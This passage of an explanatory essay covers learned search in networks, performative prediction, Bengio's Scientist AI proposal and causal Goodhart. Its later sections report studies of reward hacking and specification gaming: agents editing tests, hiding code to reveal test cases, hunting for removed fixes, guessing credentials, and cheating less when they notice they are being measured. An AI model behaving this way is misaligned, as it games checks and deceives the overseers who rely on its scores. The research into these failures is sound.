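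Part of this disagreement is over what "search" means. The critics mean a process that evaluates many candidates. Others mean any general method that takes in a problem and returns a good solution, and they point out that people rarely work through long lists of options. Someone planning a trip usually solves a few smaller problems, such as how to get to the airport, and compares only a handful of complete plans. A trained network might do something similar, using heuristics to pick out a few options to compare. The argument that search takes too much computation is strong against exhaustive search but much weaker against this mixture.

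It is also weaker for language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Each pass through the network can do only a fixed amount of computation, but the model runs one pass for every token it writes, and it can write thousands. It can therefore propose a plan, find a problem with it and try another over many passes.

### Learning inside a frozen network

Some networks keep improving after training has ended. Researchers have trained networks on many multi-armed bandit problems, each with new payouts, and then frozen the weights. Given an unseen problem, the networks first tried different levers and then settled on the best one. Some people took this as evidence that training had produced a second learning algorithm inside the network, and perhaps an inner optimizer.

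A sceptic could reply that the network only makes its actions depend on its observations, as any good policy for this task must. A network that plays the video game Pong also moves the paddle according to the ball's position, and people don't usually call that learning.

The sceptics are right that this behaviour, which looks like learning from experience, needs no search and can come from a feedback rule with a memory. For example, a player might face two slot machines, one that pays out 80% of the time and one that pays out 20%, without knowing which is which. A win on the left machine or a loss on the right multiplies the odds that the left machine is the good one by four. The best policy is therefore to keep a tally, adding 1 for each win on the left or loss on the right and subtracting 1 for each of the opposite results, and to pull the left lever whenever the tally is positive.

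The tally also fits the results on memory. After a win on the left, the best next pull depends on earlier results as well as the latest one, so an agent that doesn't carry them forward in some form will lose money. Frozen weights can't store these results during a problem. Even when training continues, an update can use the result of a pull only after the network has made that pull.

A good rule and a learning algorithm probably differ only in degree. A system that predicts the weather might learn that rain tends to last for two days. If the length of wet spells varies, it has to estimate the current pattern from recent days. As the possible patterns multiply, learning a general way to find them eventually takes fewer resources than storing a response to each. Such a system could adapt to conditions its designers never considered, even if it never compared a list of options. The bandit result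 is therefore weak evidence for search, but fairly good evidence that training can produce controllers that adapt.

### Evidence from inside trained networks

Researchers have to look at a network's internal activity to find out whether it searches. Some of the best evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Planning is unusually valuable in Sokoban because the player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to finish.

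Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that plays Sokoban without a built-in planner or an explicit model of the game. They first trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, to detect concepts useful for planning. They then traced how plans formed in that activity. Finally, they altered the plans inside the network, which changed its behaviour. This step matters because a probe alone may find information that the network never uses.

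The network also played better when it had extra time to compute before moving, and it began to benefit from that time at the same point in training as the plans appeared. Bush and colleagues found that its procedure closely resembled a parallel form of bidirectional search, which works forwards from the start and backwards from the goal until the two searches meet. This can greatly reduce the number of paths to check. If there are four options at each step and the solution takes ten steps, a simple forward search may have to check about a million paths, while two searches of five steps each cover about 2,000 in total.

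This is strong evidence that gradient descent can produce something like internal search without a programmer putting it there, but it doesn't show how common the result is. The network is recurrent, so it repeats the same computation several times before each move and can use those repetitions to run a search. Sokoban also penalises mistakes that a planner can avoid. Both conditions apply to a lesser extent in balancing a stick, where a single gain is enough.

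Chess provides evidence for a more limited kind of look-ahead. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues examined the neural network from Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, without the separate search that normally accompanies it, so the network had to choose each move in a single pass. Altering its internal activity on the squares involved in its best future moves had an unusually large effect on its current move. A probe could also predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy in positions where the network found a single best line of play.

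The chess network therefore uses information about later moves to choose the current one. But representing one good line is different from comparing several, and the two are harder to tell apart when the test includes only positions with a clear best continuation. The network may have learned to recognize a familiar combination as a whole, much as an experienced player does.

Language models prepare some of their output in advance. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote rhyming couplets. Before the model began the second line of one poem, its internal activity already represented words that could end it, including "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed the activity for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit", so the planned word influenced the words leading up to it. The model represented more than one option, but choosing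 between two rhymes requires much less than simulating the consequences of an action.

Of the three cases, the Sokoban network comes closest to the narrow definition of search, because its plans develop over repeated computation and it performs better when given more computation. The chess network and the language model look ahead, but the experiments don't establish that they score a set of alternatives and choose the best. Together, the three cases make it hard to argue that gradient descent produces only simple reactions, but they give little support to the view that any capable controller must contain a general search procedure.

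## Trained predictors that influence what they predict

A system trained only to predict can affect the outcome it is supposed to predict, because people act on its predictions. It can do so even though it has no parts that obviously act on the world, such as heaters or steering fins, and may not plan.

### How a prediction changes its target

Suppose a concert has just ended and an accident is blocking half of the main road. A navigation app predicts that a small country road will be the fastest way home. Hundreds of drivers see the prediction and take the country road, which soon becomes slower than the main one. The app records the traffic jam that its prediction caused, and the developers will train the next version on those records.

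*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example to explain performative prediction, in which making a prediction changes the thing predicted. Perdomo and colleagues introduced the idea to machine learning in 2020. The app's prediction makes itself false, but a prediction can also make itself true. If a bank's model gives a customer a high risk of default, the bank may charge that customer more interest, which makes default more likely.

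Sometimes people want a prediction to fail. Some US school districts predict which students are unlikely to graduate and give those students extra help. When the help works, the prediction turns out wrong. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) points out that accuracy can become paradoxical in such cases, because the predictions determine the interventions.

### Stable and optimal predictions

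Let θ be a model's parameters and D(θ) the data that the world produces once people use that model. Risk(θ, D) is the model's average loss on data D. Perdomo and colleagues' framework distinguishes two kinds of solution:

- A model θ_S is stable if, among all models θ, it has the lowest Risk(θ, D(θ_S)). It is the best model for the data it causes, so retraining on that data doesn't change it.
- A model θ_O is optimal if it has the lowest Risk(θ, D(θ)). Here each model faces the data that it causes itself.

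Suppose a model publishes the chance, p, that each of many similar banks will fail within a year. Without a forecast, 30% of them fail. A forecast of failure makes customers withdraw their money, and each percentage point in the forecast adds half a point to the true chance, q:

q = 0.3 + 0.5p

The loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where failure counts as 1 and survival as 0. On average this comes to:

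(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is the forecast's error. The second measures how unpredictable the event is, and it is largest when q is 50%.

A model trained on old records forecasts a 30% chance of bank failure. Once people read the forecast, 45% of the banks fail. Developers retrain the model on the new records and publish 45%, which raises failures to 52.5%. Further rounds approach the stable point of 60%, where the forecast matches the true chance and the average loss is 0.24.

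A forecast of 100% has the lowest average loss, 0.20, even though only 80% of the banks then fail. An event with an 80% chance is easier to predict than one with a 60% chance, and this more than makes up for the error. The model with the lowest loss therefore exaggerates the danger and causes more banks to fail.

Fortunately, optimal points are usually much harder to find than stable ones. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that repeated retraining tends to reach a stable point quickly if the world responds smoothly enough to changes in the model. Finding an optimal point generally requires exploring how the world would respond to all the different models. In the bank example, developers whose forecast is 60% could discover the advantage of forecasting 100% by publishing other forecasts and comparing the results, but ordinary retraining doesn't include that comparison.

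### Testing whether learners exploit their influence

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, investigated which training methods would find solutions like the 100% forecast. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learner's future inputs caused by its own outputs. Krueger and colleagues designed very simple tests to distinguish an incentive that is merely present, because some behaviour would improve the score, from one that training can teach a learner to pursue.

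In one test, a learner makes two predictions at each step. Both targets are drawn from Gaussian distributions centred on zero, and the loss is the squared error, so the best predictions at any single step are (0, 0). But if the second prediction is above 0.5, the first target is exactly zero at the next step.

If the first target's variance is otherwise 1, like the second's, a learner that always predicts (0, 0) has an average total loss of 2. A learner whose second prediction stays just above 0.5 has 0.25 more loss on the second target but 1 less on the first, so its average total loss is about 1.25, even though it makes a worse prediction at every step.

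Learners trained with plain gradient descent almost never learned to do this. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it ranks them by performance, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. The ranking used the same loss as before, measured on the last step of the interval, but the learners now often predicted above 0.5.

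The ranking favours such learners because a learner whose prediction is above 0.5 now probably had one above 0.5 a step earlier. Its first target is therefore zero, its current loss is low, and the program copies it.

Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 learners, and plotted the results without listing failure rates. Larger populations failed more often because they were more likely to contain an unusual learner that benefited from its own influence. Shorter intervals also led to more failures because they gave the program more chances to copy such learners.

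### Cooperating with a future self

The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Here, a learner plays against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the immediate reward by 0.5 and lowers the next one by 1. A learner that always defects therefore averages −0.5, while one that always cooperates averages 0. Krueger and colleagues set the learners to count only the immediate reward, so a learner passed the test by defecting. A learner that cooperated was giving up immediate reward for a better situation later.

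Learners trained without a population passed the test. With large populations and short intervals between copying, many learners cooperated, even when the program copied learners after every step. A small example, adapted from one in the paper, shows how this can happen. Five learners are all cooperating and earning 0 when one switches to defecting. It earns 0.5, and the program copies it over another learner. The copy also earns 0.5 on its first move, but each defector then earns −0.5 on later moves because its previous move was a defection. Both defectors fall below the three cooperators in the ranking, and the program replaces them with copies of cooperators.

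Krueger and colleagues suspected two mechanisms and tested each separately. In one experiment, they replaced population-based training with an outer algorithm that adjusted learners to maximize their total reward over an interval. The learners cooperated only when the interval was longer than one step, as expected if a longer time horizon caused the cooperation.

The other experiment used Q-learning without an outer algorithm. The learner kept an average of the rewards that had followed each move and usually chose the move with the higher average. In 10 of 30 runs, it came to cooperate most of the time. In those periods, most of its cooperative moves followed earlier cooperation and earned 0, so cooperation usually had the higher average. If the learner switched to defecting, the first defection earned 0.5 but later ones earned −0.5, so the average for defection soon fell again.

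These failures occurred only when the learner started as if it had just cooperated, with one invented memory of defecting after a defection. Otherwise, Q-learning always learned to defect. Still, the result shows that setting a learner to ignore future rewards, a safeguard some researchers favour, doesn't guarantee that it will behave as if it ignores them.

### Context swapping and the simulated news site

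Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which trains several learners in separate copies of an environment and moves each learner to a different copy at every step. When a learner cooperates, the benefit goes to the next learner in that copy, so cooperating no longer improves the first learner's rank.

Context swapping greatly reduced the unwanted behaviour in both tests, usually to about the level of plain training. The main exception was small populations with very short intervals. With 10 learners and copying after every step, they still cooperated up to 20% of the time. All the Q-learning runs passed.

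The remedy didn't work in a more elaborate simulation of a news site. The site had ten types of user and ten types of article, and a small network predicted which article each user would click. Putting an article at the top for one type of user increased that type's interest in the article's topic. Users who liked the top article also became more likely to return. The network could therefore become more accurate by changing users' tastes or by changing which users visited the site.

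Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with 20 learners each, with and without population-based training, which copied the most accurate learners every ten steps. It made predictions improve faster, but users' interests also changed faster and further. After a few hundred steps, the site typically had only one type of user left. At the same accuracy, population-based training caused more change than plain training when accuracy was above about 60%, and less when it was below. This suggests that only fairly strong learners could benefit from changes in the users.

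The simulation was designed so that even the plain recommender changed its readers. The evidence is the additional change that occurred when the program selected learners by their results. Context swapping had no significant effect on that change, probably because each copy of the site developed its own readership. Recommendations that worked for one readership could be wrong for the next.

### Which consequences affect the score

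In the Gaussian test, plain gradient descent and population-based training used the same loss but favoured different behaviour. Gradient descent adjusted each prediction according to its effect on the current loss and took the current state as given. Population-based training compared learners whose states already reflected their own earlier predictions, so the consequences of those predictions affected which learners survived.

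The same difference appears in the bank example. At the stable forecast of 60%, the slope of the loss is 2(p − q) = 0 if we hold the banks' true chance of failure fixed, so gradient descent on the latest records stops there. If we include the forecast's effect on the banks, the slope is −0.1, so a selector that compared forecasts after publication would favour a higher forecast.

A predictor can thus influence its target without pressure from training to do so. Pressure arises when the influence affects later scores and the selector uses those scores to choose between candidates. The tests made both conditions easy to meet, so we can't infer from them how often real recommenders learn to exploit their influence. But they show that a small change in the training procedure can be enough to teach a predictor to do this, even if the loss stays the same.

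### Better scoring rules

Researchers have since looked for ways to score forecasts without rewarding influence. A scoring rule is "strictly proper" if forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting their true beliefs. The squared error has this property as long as the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) showed that strictly proper rules can reward manipulation when the forecast does affect the outcome, as the 100% forecast illustrates. Chan also constructed a simple class of rules that avoids this in the same model. For yes-or-no events, *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) developed rules that keep the gap between the best-scoring forecast and an honest one as small as desired.

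*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) takes another approach, making forecasters compete in a zero-sum game. Suppose two forecasters cover the same banks, customers respond to the average of their forecasts, and each forecaster's score is the other's loss minus its own. If both announce a 100% chance that a bank will fail, the true chance is 80% and they tie. If one drops to 90%, the average is 95% and the true chance is 77.5%. The forecaster at 90% is now closer to the truth and wins. A forecaster no longer gains by making bank failures more predictable, because that lowers both losses equally. Context swapping works similarly, by letting another learner share the benefit of one learner's influence.

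Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that social events can always be predicted accurately and efficiently, no matter how the predictions influence them, but also showed that such predictions are often undesirable. The stable forecast of 60% is accurate, but it makes twice as many banks fail as would have otherwise.

### Does an oracle act?

Manheim described an oracle's output as the product of pure selection because an oracle can't directly affect anything. Manheim's doubt about oracles concerned people's reliance on them, and we can use the bank example to quantify the effect of that reliance. If nobody reads the forecast, the honest answer and the best-scoring answer are both 30%. If each point in the forecast adds a tenth of a point to the chance of failure, the honest answer is about 33% and the best-scoring one about 31%. If each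 point adds half a point, they are 60% and 100%. The model can do more harm in the last case only because people rely on it more, not because it has gained any new powers.

Saying that a widely used oracle doesn't act is therefore a weak defence of it. A stronger defence, developed by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, is that training never rewarded the oracle for the effects of its answers.

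### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) argues that training a system to maximize reward can give it dangerous aims, and that the safest form of AI would be strictly non-agentic. It proposes an alternative called "Scientist AI". *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson et al., 2026) gives a more formal argument for the central part of Scientist AI, the Predictor, which estimates the probability that a statement is true.

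Bengio and colleagues' design starts with the training data. If a banker writes "our bank is sound", the system records that the banker wrote this, not that the bank is sound. The Predictor then has to explain the remark, perhaps by the bank's health or by the banker's wish to calm customers. They intend this to stop the Predictor from adopting the goals of the people whose writing it learns from.

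The training must also be "consequence-invariant". It uses a fixed dataset, and no part of it may reward or select a Predictor for what happens after people use its answers. Developers therefore can't choose between saved versions by comparing the errors they make in use. The Predictor may forecast the effects of its own answers, but causing a change "does not increase its training objective" (*AI Safety*, 2026).

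Before releasing an answer, separate code uses the Predictor to estimate how likely the answer is to cause specified harms, and withholds the answer if the risk is too high. In the bank example, the Predictor could estimate the failure rate that would follow each possible forecast. The code could then publish 60%, the forecast that would prove accurate, or publish nothing and leave the rate at 30%.

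Bengio and colleagues also prove a limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

They first group Predictors by their loss. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R is one in a million and C is 100, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most one in 10,000. They argue that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, which few Predictors would make by chance. They argue that C is small because consequence-invariant training does not directly favor those few.

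### Objections to the non-agentic predictor

One objection is that a capable Predictor might develop an internal optimizer with its own goal, even though training never rewarded one. Bengio and colleagues reply that the optimizer would have to distort many safety-related answers in a consistent way, and that Predictors which do this should be rare at every level of loss. The reply depends on C and R being small, and the argument that they are small is about an unfinished design. For example, Bengio and colleagues give requirements for the step that labels the training text, but not a completed algorithm.

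The proof also leaves out harms that don't require many coordinated errors or very large errors. For example, a single accurate forecast could start a bank run. The check before release might catch this if someone has listed bank runs as a harm and the data contain enough information to foresee one. Bengio and colleagues explicitly exclude deliberate misuse and honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power.

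More than one forecast may also be accurate. Suppose a forecast of 10% reassures customers and 10% of banks fail, while a forecast of 90% causes panic and 90% fail. Either forecast would be accurate. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice between them to the surrounding code, which must use explicit rules that people can audit. The pipeline still steers the world, but people can inspect how it does so, which is an advantage over a network that has learned to favor one outcome in a way nobody can see.

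People can also build an agent around a predictor. A program could propose a thousand actions, use the Predictor to forecast the results of each, and carry out the one with the best forecast. The greenhouse network with simulated heating schedules worked this way, and it could overheat the thermometer in the same way. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees neither rule out such uses nor establish that the resulting agents are safe.

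### Fixed data and data the model has affected

Training a predictor on fixed data removes the pressure to influence later scores, but decisions based on its predictions can still cause harm. Krueger and colleagues describe one such model, which predicted a lower risk from pneumonia for patients with asthma. These patients had done better because they had received more aggressive care. If a hospital treated them less aggressively because of the prediction, it would remove the cause of their low risk.

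The bank example gives a different result for each way of training:

| How developers choose the forecast | Published forecast | Banks that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Train once on records from before publication | 30% | 45% |
| Retrain repeatedly on the latest records | 60% | 60% |
| Compare published forecasts and keep the one with the lowest loss | 100% | 80% |

Repeated retraining makes the forecast accurate but leads to more failures than training once. The selector in the last row also rewards a false forecast for the failures it causes. Calling both procedures "training on live data" would hide this difference.

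Bengio and colleagues allow observations made after release to enter the dataset for a later Predictor. Their method therefore resembles the middle row over several generations, except that the later Predictor can treat the earlier forecasts as causes of what happened. It would resemble the last row only if people also used real-world results to decide which Predictors to keep, and the method forbids this.

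That rule may be hard to enforce outside a single company. Suppose each region has its own bank forecaster, and every few years the regions with the least accurate forecasters switch to copies of the most accurate. This is population-based training. The forecasters that exaggerate the danger will spread, even if no developer intends this selection and every training run uses a fixed dataset.

Developers first train language models to predict text that already exists, so the training data is close to fixed. *testing for consequence blindness in llms using the hi ads*, a post by one of the researchers behind the 2020 experiments, agrees that this should produce a model whose outputs don't depend on the effects they would have. But it suggests that this could fail, for example if the model contains an internal optimizer or simply imitates goal-directed people in the training text.

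The post proposes briefly training a language model on the prisoner's dilemma test, with only the immediate reward, to see whether it cooperates with its future self. It reports no results, and a positive result might be hard to interpret. A commenter objected that a model might cooperate because it was imitating a person who would. The author suggested using tasks far from the training text, perhaps in an invented language, to make imitation less likely. A capable model might also recognize the test, since the 2020 paper is probably in its training data.

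After training a model to predict text, developers often train it further by rewarding answers that human evaluators prefer. Bengio and colleagues note that this directly rewards answers for their effects on the evaluators' preferences.

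## Causal Goodhart when the selected system acts

Suppose a school wants its students to learn, and an app logs how long each of them studies. In a simple model, a student's motivation, M, follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a variance of 1. Learning, G, is the goal, and logged study time, P, is the proxy:

G = M

P = M + a

The term a is how much software inflates the log, for example by counting time when the app is open but nobody is reading. When a is zero, the log tracks learning perfectly.

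The school might use the log to award scholarships. With a = 0, the 1% of students with the most logged time average about 2.67 on both P and G. These students have learned a lot, and picking them doesn't change anyone's log, so there is no causal failure.

The school might instead test versions of the app with values of a from 0 to 3, each on a large group of similar students, and keep the one with the highest average P. That version has a = 3. Its students average 3 on P and 0 on G, so they learn no more than they would have without the app.

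Or the school might train a planner on old logs, in which a was always zero. The planner learns that each extra unit of logged time goes with an extra unit of learning, which is true of every student in the logs. The school then lets the planner adjust the app. The planner predicts that a = 3 will raise learning by 3 and chooses that setting, but learning does not change.

All three uses involve selection, since training the planner means selecting a model that fits the logs. The contest and the planner still lead to causal Goodhart, because the selected app or planner changes the log.

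### The same result from different errors

The planner has a false belief about what its action does. If it aims at learning and someone tells it that inflating the log doesn't teach anyone anything, it will leave a at zero.

The winner of the contest could be a few lines of code that round every session up, with no beliefs at all. A sophisticated version that correctly predicted G = 0 would also win, because the contest rewards only P. Better information about cause and effect won't help, so the school has to change the score, perhaps to an exam that the app can't alter.

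This difference helps resolve a disagreement between two works from 2018. Manheim and Garrabrant wrote that causal failure doesn't require an incorrect understanding of the relationships involved, while *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* calls it "always a mistake of understanding". In the contest, the school made a mistake when it chose the score, but the selected app makes none.

The contest is a case of regressional Goodhart if the cases are versions of the app, since a is then the gap between proxy and goal, and choosing a high P also chooses a high a. But the failure is causal if the cases are students. Garrabrant's test for causal failure is whether the problem goes away when we find cases with a high proxy value instead of causing them. It does here, because students who log a lot of time by themselves have learned a lot, and students whose logs the app has inflated haven't. Unlike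 a lucky score, the failure also won't shrink on a retest, since the winning app will add 3 to next year's logs too.

### Learning the wrong cause from an expert

Systems that learn by imitation often make the planner's mistake. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from recordings of a human driver. The recordings show the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on. This rule predicts the human driver's actions well, but when the network is driving, the light comes on only if the network has already braked.

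To test the problem, de Haan and colleagues gave networks an extra input, the expert's previous action. In the video game Pong, the network with this input was better at predicting moves in recordings it hadn't been trained on, but worse at playing. The paper also cites driving experiments by Wang and colleagues in a realistic video game, where a network given the car's recent path predicted the expert better than an otherwise identical network without it. But the network given the path drove about half as far and averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the other.

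A network can learn to rely on the previous action because it usually predicts the next one. If a driver keeps the pedals as they are in 95 out of 100 frames, a network that always repeats the last action is right 95% of the time, but it never moves off if it starts in a parked car.

De Haan and colleagues' remedy treats each input as either a cause of the expert's action or not, so 20 inputs give about a million possible sets of causes. They trained one network that could act on any of these sets, then used interventions to find the correct set. In one version, they asked the expert what to do in the situations where the sets led to the most different actions. In the other, they ran the network with different sets and compared the rewards it earned.

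Comparing rewards avoids the need for an expert. But if the reward is a proxy that the candidates can inflate, the trials will favour whichever candidate inflates it most, as in the school's contest. To fix the planner's problem without this side effect, the school would have to measure learning in its trials.

Imitation learning still has this problem. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists robots that ignore their instructions and tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint. Researchers have found fixes for particular cases. For example, *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people look to train networks to attend to what matters. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, nobody has shown that any of these fixes works in other cases. Consulting the expert throughout training is a more general remedy, but it takes a lot of the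 expert's time.

More data doesn't always help either. In one case that the 2026 paper analyses, part of a network trained by imitation could match its target exactly by copying one of its inputs, so no amount of further recordings would have removed this shortcut. The old study logs have the same weakness. Since a was zero for every student, the planner couldn't learn what changing a does from more of these logs.

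Some researchers prefer to call the driving failures covariate shift, meaning that a network in use encounters situations that were rare in its training data. The two descriptions are compatible, because the network's own driving creates the unfamiliar situations and its reliance on the wrong input makes it respond badly to them.

### Actions mistaken for evidence

A sequence model, which learns to predict the next event in a record, can make a related error about its own actions. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) illustrate this error in *Shaking the foundations* with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, so a model trained on records of the expert learns that whichever box someone opens contains the prize.

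The model then has to choose a box without information about where the prize is. It picks at random, since the expert opened each box half the time. It then treats its own pick as if the expert, who knew where the prize was, had made it. As a result, it predicts with certainty that it will find the prize, when the true chance is 50%.

Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. Their solution is to treat the model's actions as interventions, which carry no information about what was already in the boxes. The same correction works for the school's planner. Writing do(P = 3) for the act of setting logged time to 3, we have:

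E[G | P = 3] = 3

E[G | do(P = 3)] = 0

The first line is the average learning of students who happen to have logged 3, and the second is the average for students whose logs someone has set to 3. We can calculate only the first from the old logs.

Telling a model what outcome we want can cause the same error. Suppose an expert sailor sails on calm days, always arriving safely, and stays in port on stormy days. A model is trained on the sailor's records, which don't include the weather. If we ask it which action goes with a safe arrival, it will always answer "sail", even in a storm that could sink the boat, because the request for a safe arrival acts as evidence that the sea is calm. Ortega and colleagues warn that planning methods that start from a desired outcome fail in this way when relevant information is hidden.

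The problem is smaller when the model can see what the expert saw, and further training can remove it. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) argues that it is efficient to learn the structure of a task from records first and then remove the delusion with a little training on the right data.

Language models roughly follow this pattern, since they learn from existing text before post-training turns them into assistants. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) found that post-training teaches models to recognize their own text, at least implicitly. They measured entropy, which is low when a model puts most of its probability on a few possible next words. A post-trained 70-billion-parameter model had much lower entropy when reading its own answers than when reading other models' answers to the same questions. The version without post-training showed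 almost no difference.

The effect was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and was stronger in larger models. In a model whose training stages were available separately, the effect first appeared when developers trained the model on example answers, and only in text marked as the assistant's. Later stages strengthened the effect and extended it to other text.

A model that can recognize its own text has the information it needs to treat that text as an action. Whether it does so is less clear, since a model that took its own words as evidence could also grow more confident as it went on. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that it does, based on an experiment with an agent choosing moves on a grid. Researchers interrupted the agent's reasoning, added a sentence claiming that a second look at the grid showed its second-choice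 move to be correct, and made it choose immediately. The agent switched every time if it had given its first choice a probability below 70%, and it still switched in 62.5% of cases when that probability was 95% or above.

Nobody had rechecked the grid. The agent treated a sentence in its own reasoning as a report about the world, much as the model in the box example treated its guess as a report about the prize. The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers wrote the sentence and the agent had no chance to check it.

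### When tampering wins the contest

The contest favours inflation only if inflating P takes less effort than raising it by teaching. Suppose each version of the app has three units of effort to divide between the two. A unit spent on inflation adds 1 to P, and a unit spent on teaching adds t to both P and G. If students learn easily and t is 1.5, the winning version only teaches, and both P and G reach 4.5. If the material is hard and t is 0.2, teaching alone gives 0.6, so the version that only inflates wins with P = 3 and G = 0. Whether selection on the same score rewards honest work or tampering therefore depends on how hard the task is.

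Reinforcement learning is a contest of this kind between ways of acting. Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high reward without completing the intended task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports that some training environments for computer use inadvertently rewarded the model for guessing login credentials. The model learned to do this, and related reward hacking spread to environments that weren't part of its training. Anthropic audited all the computer-use environments and removed the faulty ones from later training runs.

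Comparisons of models before and after this kind of training support the same conclusion. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested four pairs of open-weight models in eight settings. In each pair, developers had made the second model from the first with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. In every pair, the second model exploited flaws in its instructions or scoring more often, with increases ranging from 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in coding settings and 43% in the others.

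In one of their settings, a customer service agent has to send each customer a link for rating the conversation. The agent can raise its average rating by not sending the link to angry customers. If half the customers would give 5 stars and half would give 1, the average rises from 3 to 5 without anyone getting better service. This is a small version of the contest, and the agent can do it without misunderstanding anything.

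These comparisons may overstate the effect of training on a model's willingness to cheat. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that some of the earlier models weren't able to finish the more complicated tasks, so they couldn't have cheated successfully. But greater ability also helps selection produce this failure, since a contest can only reward tampering that some candidate manages to carry out.

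### Which reward hacks are causal

Reward hacking is a broader category than causal Goodhart. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) distinguishes several behaviours of coding agents. Some alter the program that runs the tests, and some change the tests or their expected results. Others leave the tests alone and write code that works only for the examples they can see.

Changing the tests or the program that runs them is what Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation, the plainest form of causal Goodhart. Code that fits only the visible examples is different because selection alone can produce it. If we generated a million programs at random and kept those that passed the visible tests, some would fit only those examples, even though none had changed the tests.

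Looking up the answer is harder to classify. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) gave coding models 20 difficult tasks from large open-source projects. A real fix already existed for each task, but Gui had removed it from the test environment and cut off the internet. Nearly every model still searched for the fix instead of working it out, first in the project's history and then in the rest of the file system. These attempts were rare on the easier problems and concentrated on the hardest ones, as we would expect from the example with teaching and inflation.

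A model that found and copied the real fix would pass the tests with correct code, which might satisfy a user who only wanted the bug fixed. But the developers who use the task for training want the model to get better at fixing bugs, and copying the answer raises the proxy, the test score, without advancing that goal. Whether the copying counts as causal Goodhart therefore depends on whose goal we compare with the proxy.

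### How often models cheat

METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, found that cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made the model's ability hard to measure. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes 50% of the time. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, but with an uncertainty range of 13 to 11,400 hours. In one case, the model hid code in an intermediate submission to reveal the tests it would face. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup.

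According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, agents cheated in at least 16% of their successful runs on tasks that take a person eight hours or more.

Other tests use tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, so every apparent success is a hack. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, gives these rates for that model and the earlier Opus 4.6:

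| Type of impossible task | Instruction not to cheat | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | No | 37.5% | 45.0% |
| Coding | Yes | 20.0% | 37.5% |
| Using a computer's screen and controls | No | 13.3% | 24.0% |
| Using a computer's screen and controls | Yes | 3.8% | 31.6% |

Mythos Preview cheated much less often with the instruction, but Opus 4.6 cheated more often on the computer-use tasks with it than without it. These rates don't measure how often the models cheat in ordinary use, where most tasks have an honest solution.

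Whether cheating is becoming less common is also unclear. *EvilGenie* (2025) found no significant trend over time among the models it covered, and raised the possibility that better models cheat just as much but on harder tasks. It also found far more cheating on ambiguous problems than on clear ones, though it included only nine ambiguous problems. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 successfully cheated in training at or near the lowest rate of any of its recent models.

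*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a November 2026 test in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on a benchmark of tasks that tempt models to cheat, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. But in one of the environments where Fable 5.2 did cheat, a line in the prompt saying that the benchmark measured agents' behaviour cut its rate from 34% to 7%. The same line only reduced Fable 5.1's rate from 57% to 53%. On a separate task that scored the speed of a program, Fable 5.2 moved an unusual amount of work outside the part that the test timed. These were quick experiments, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

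If the effect of that one line is real, it fits the contest better than the planner. A model that cheated because it misunderstood the task would have little reason to stop when it learned that someone was measuring its behaviour.

In 2018, Manheim reasonably expected causal failures to show up in deployment rather than in limited tests. Coding agents now train and take tests on computers where they may be able to access the files used to measure their work, so developers can see some of these failures before release. But developers can't count on seeing failures that depend on how people or markets respond.

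### Changing conditions

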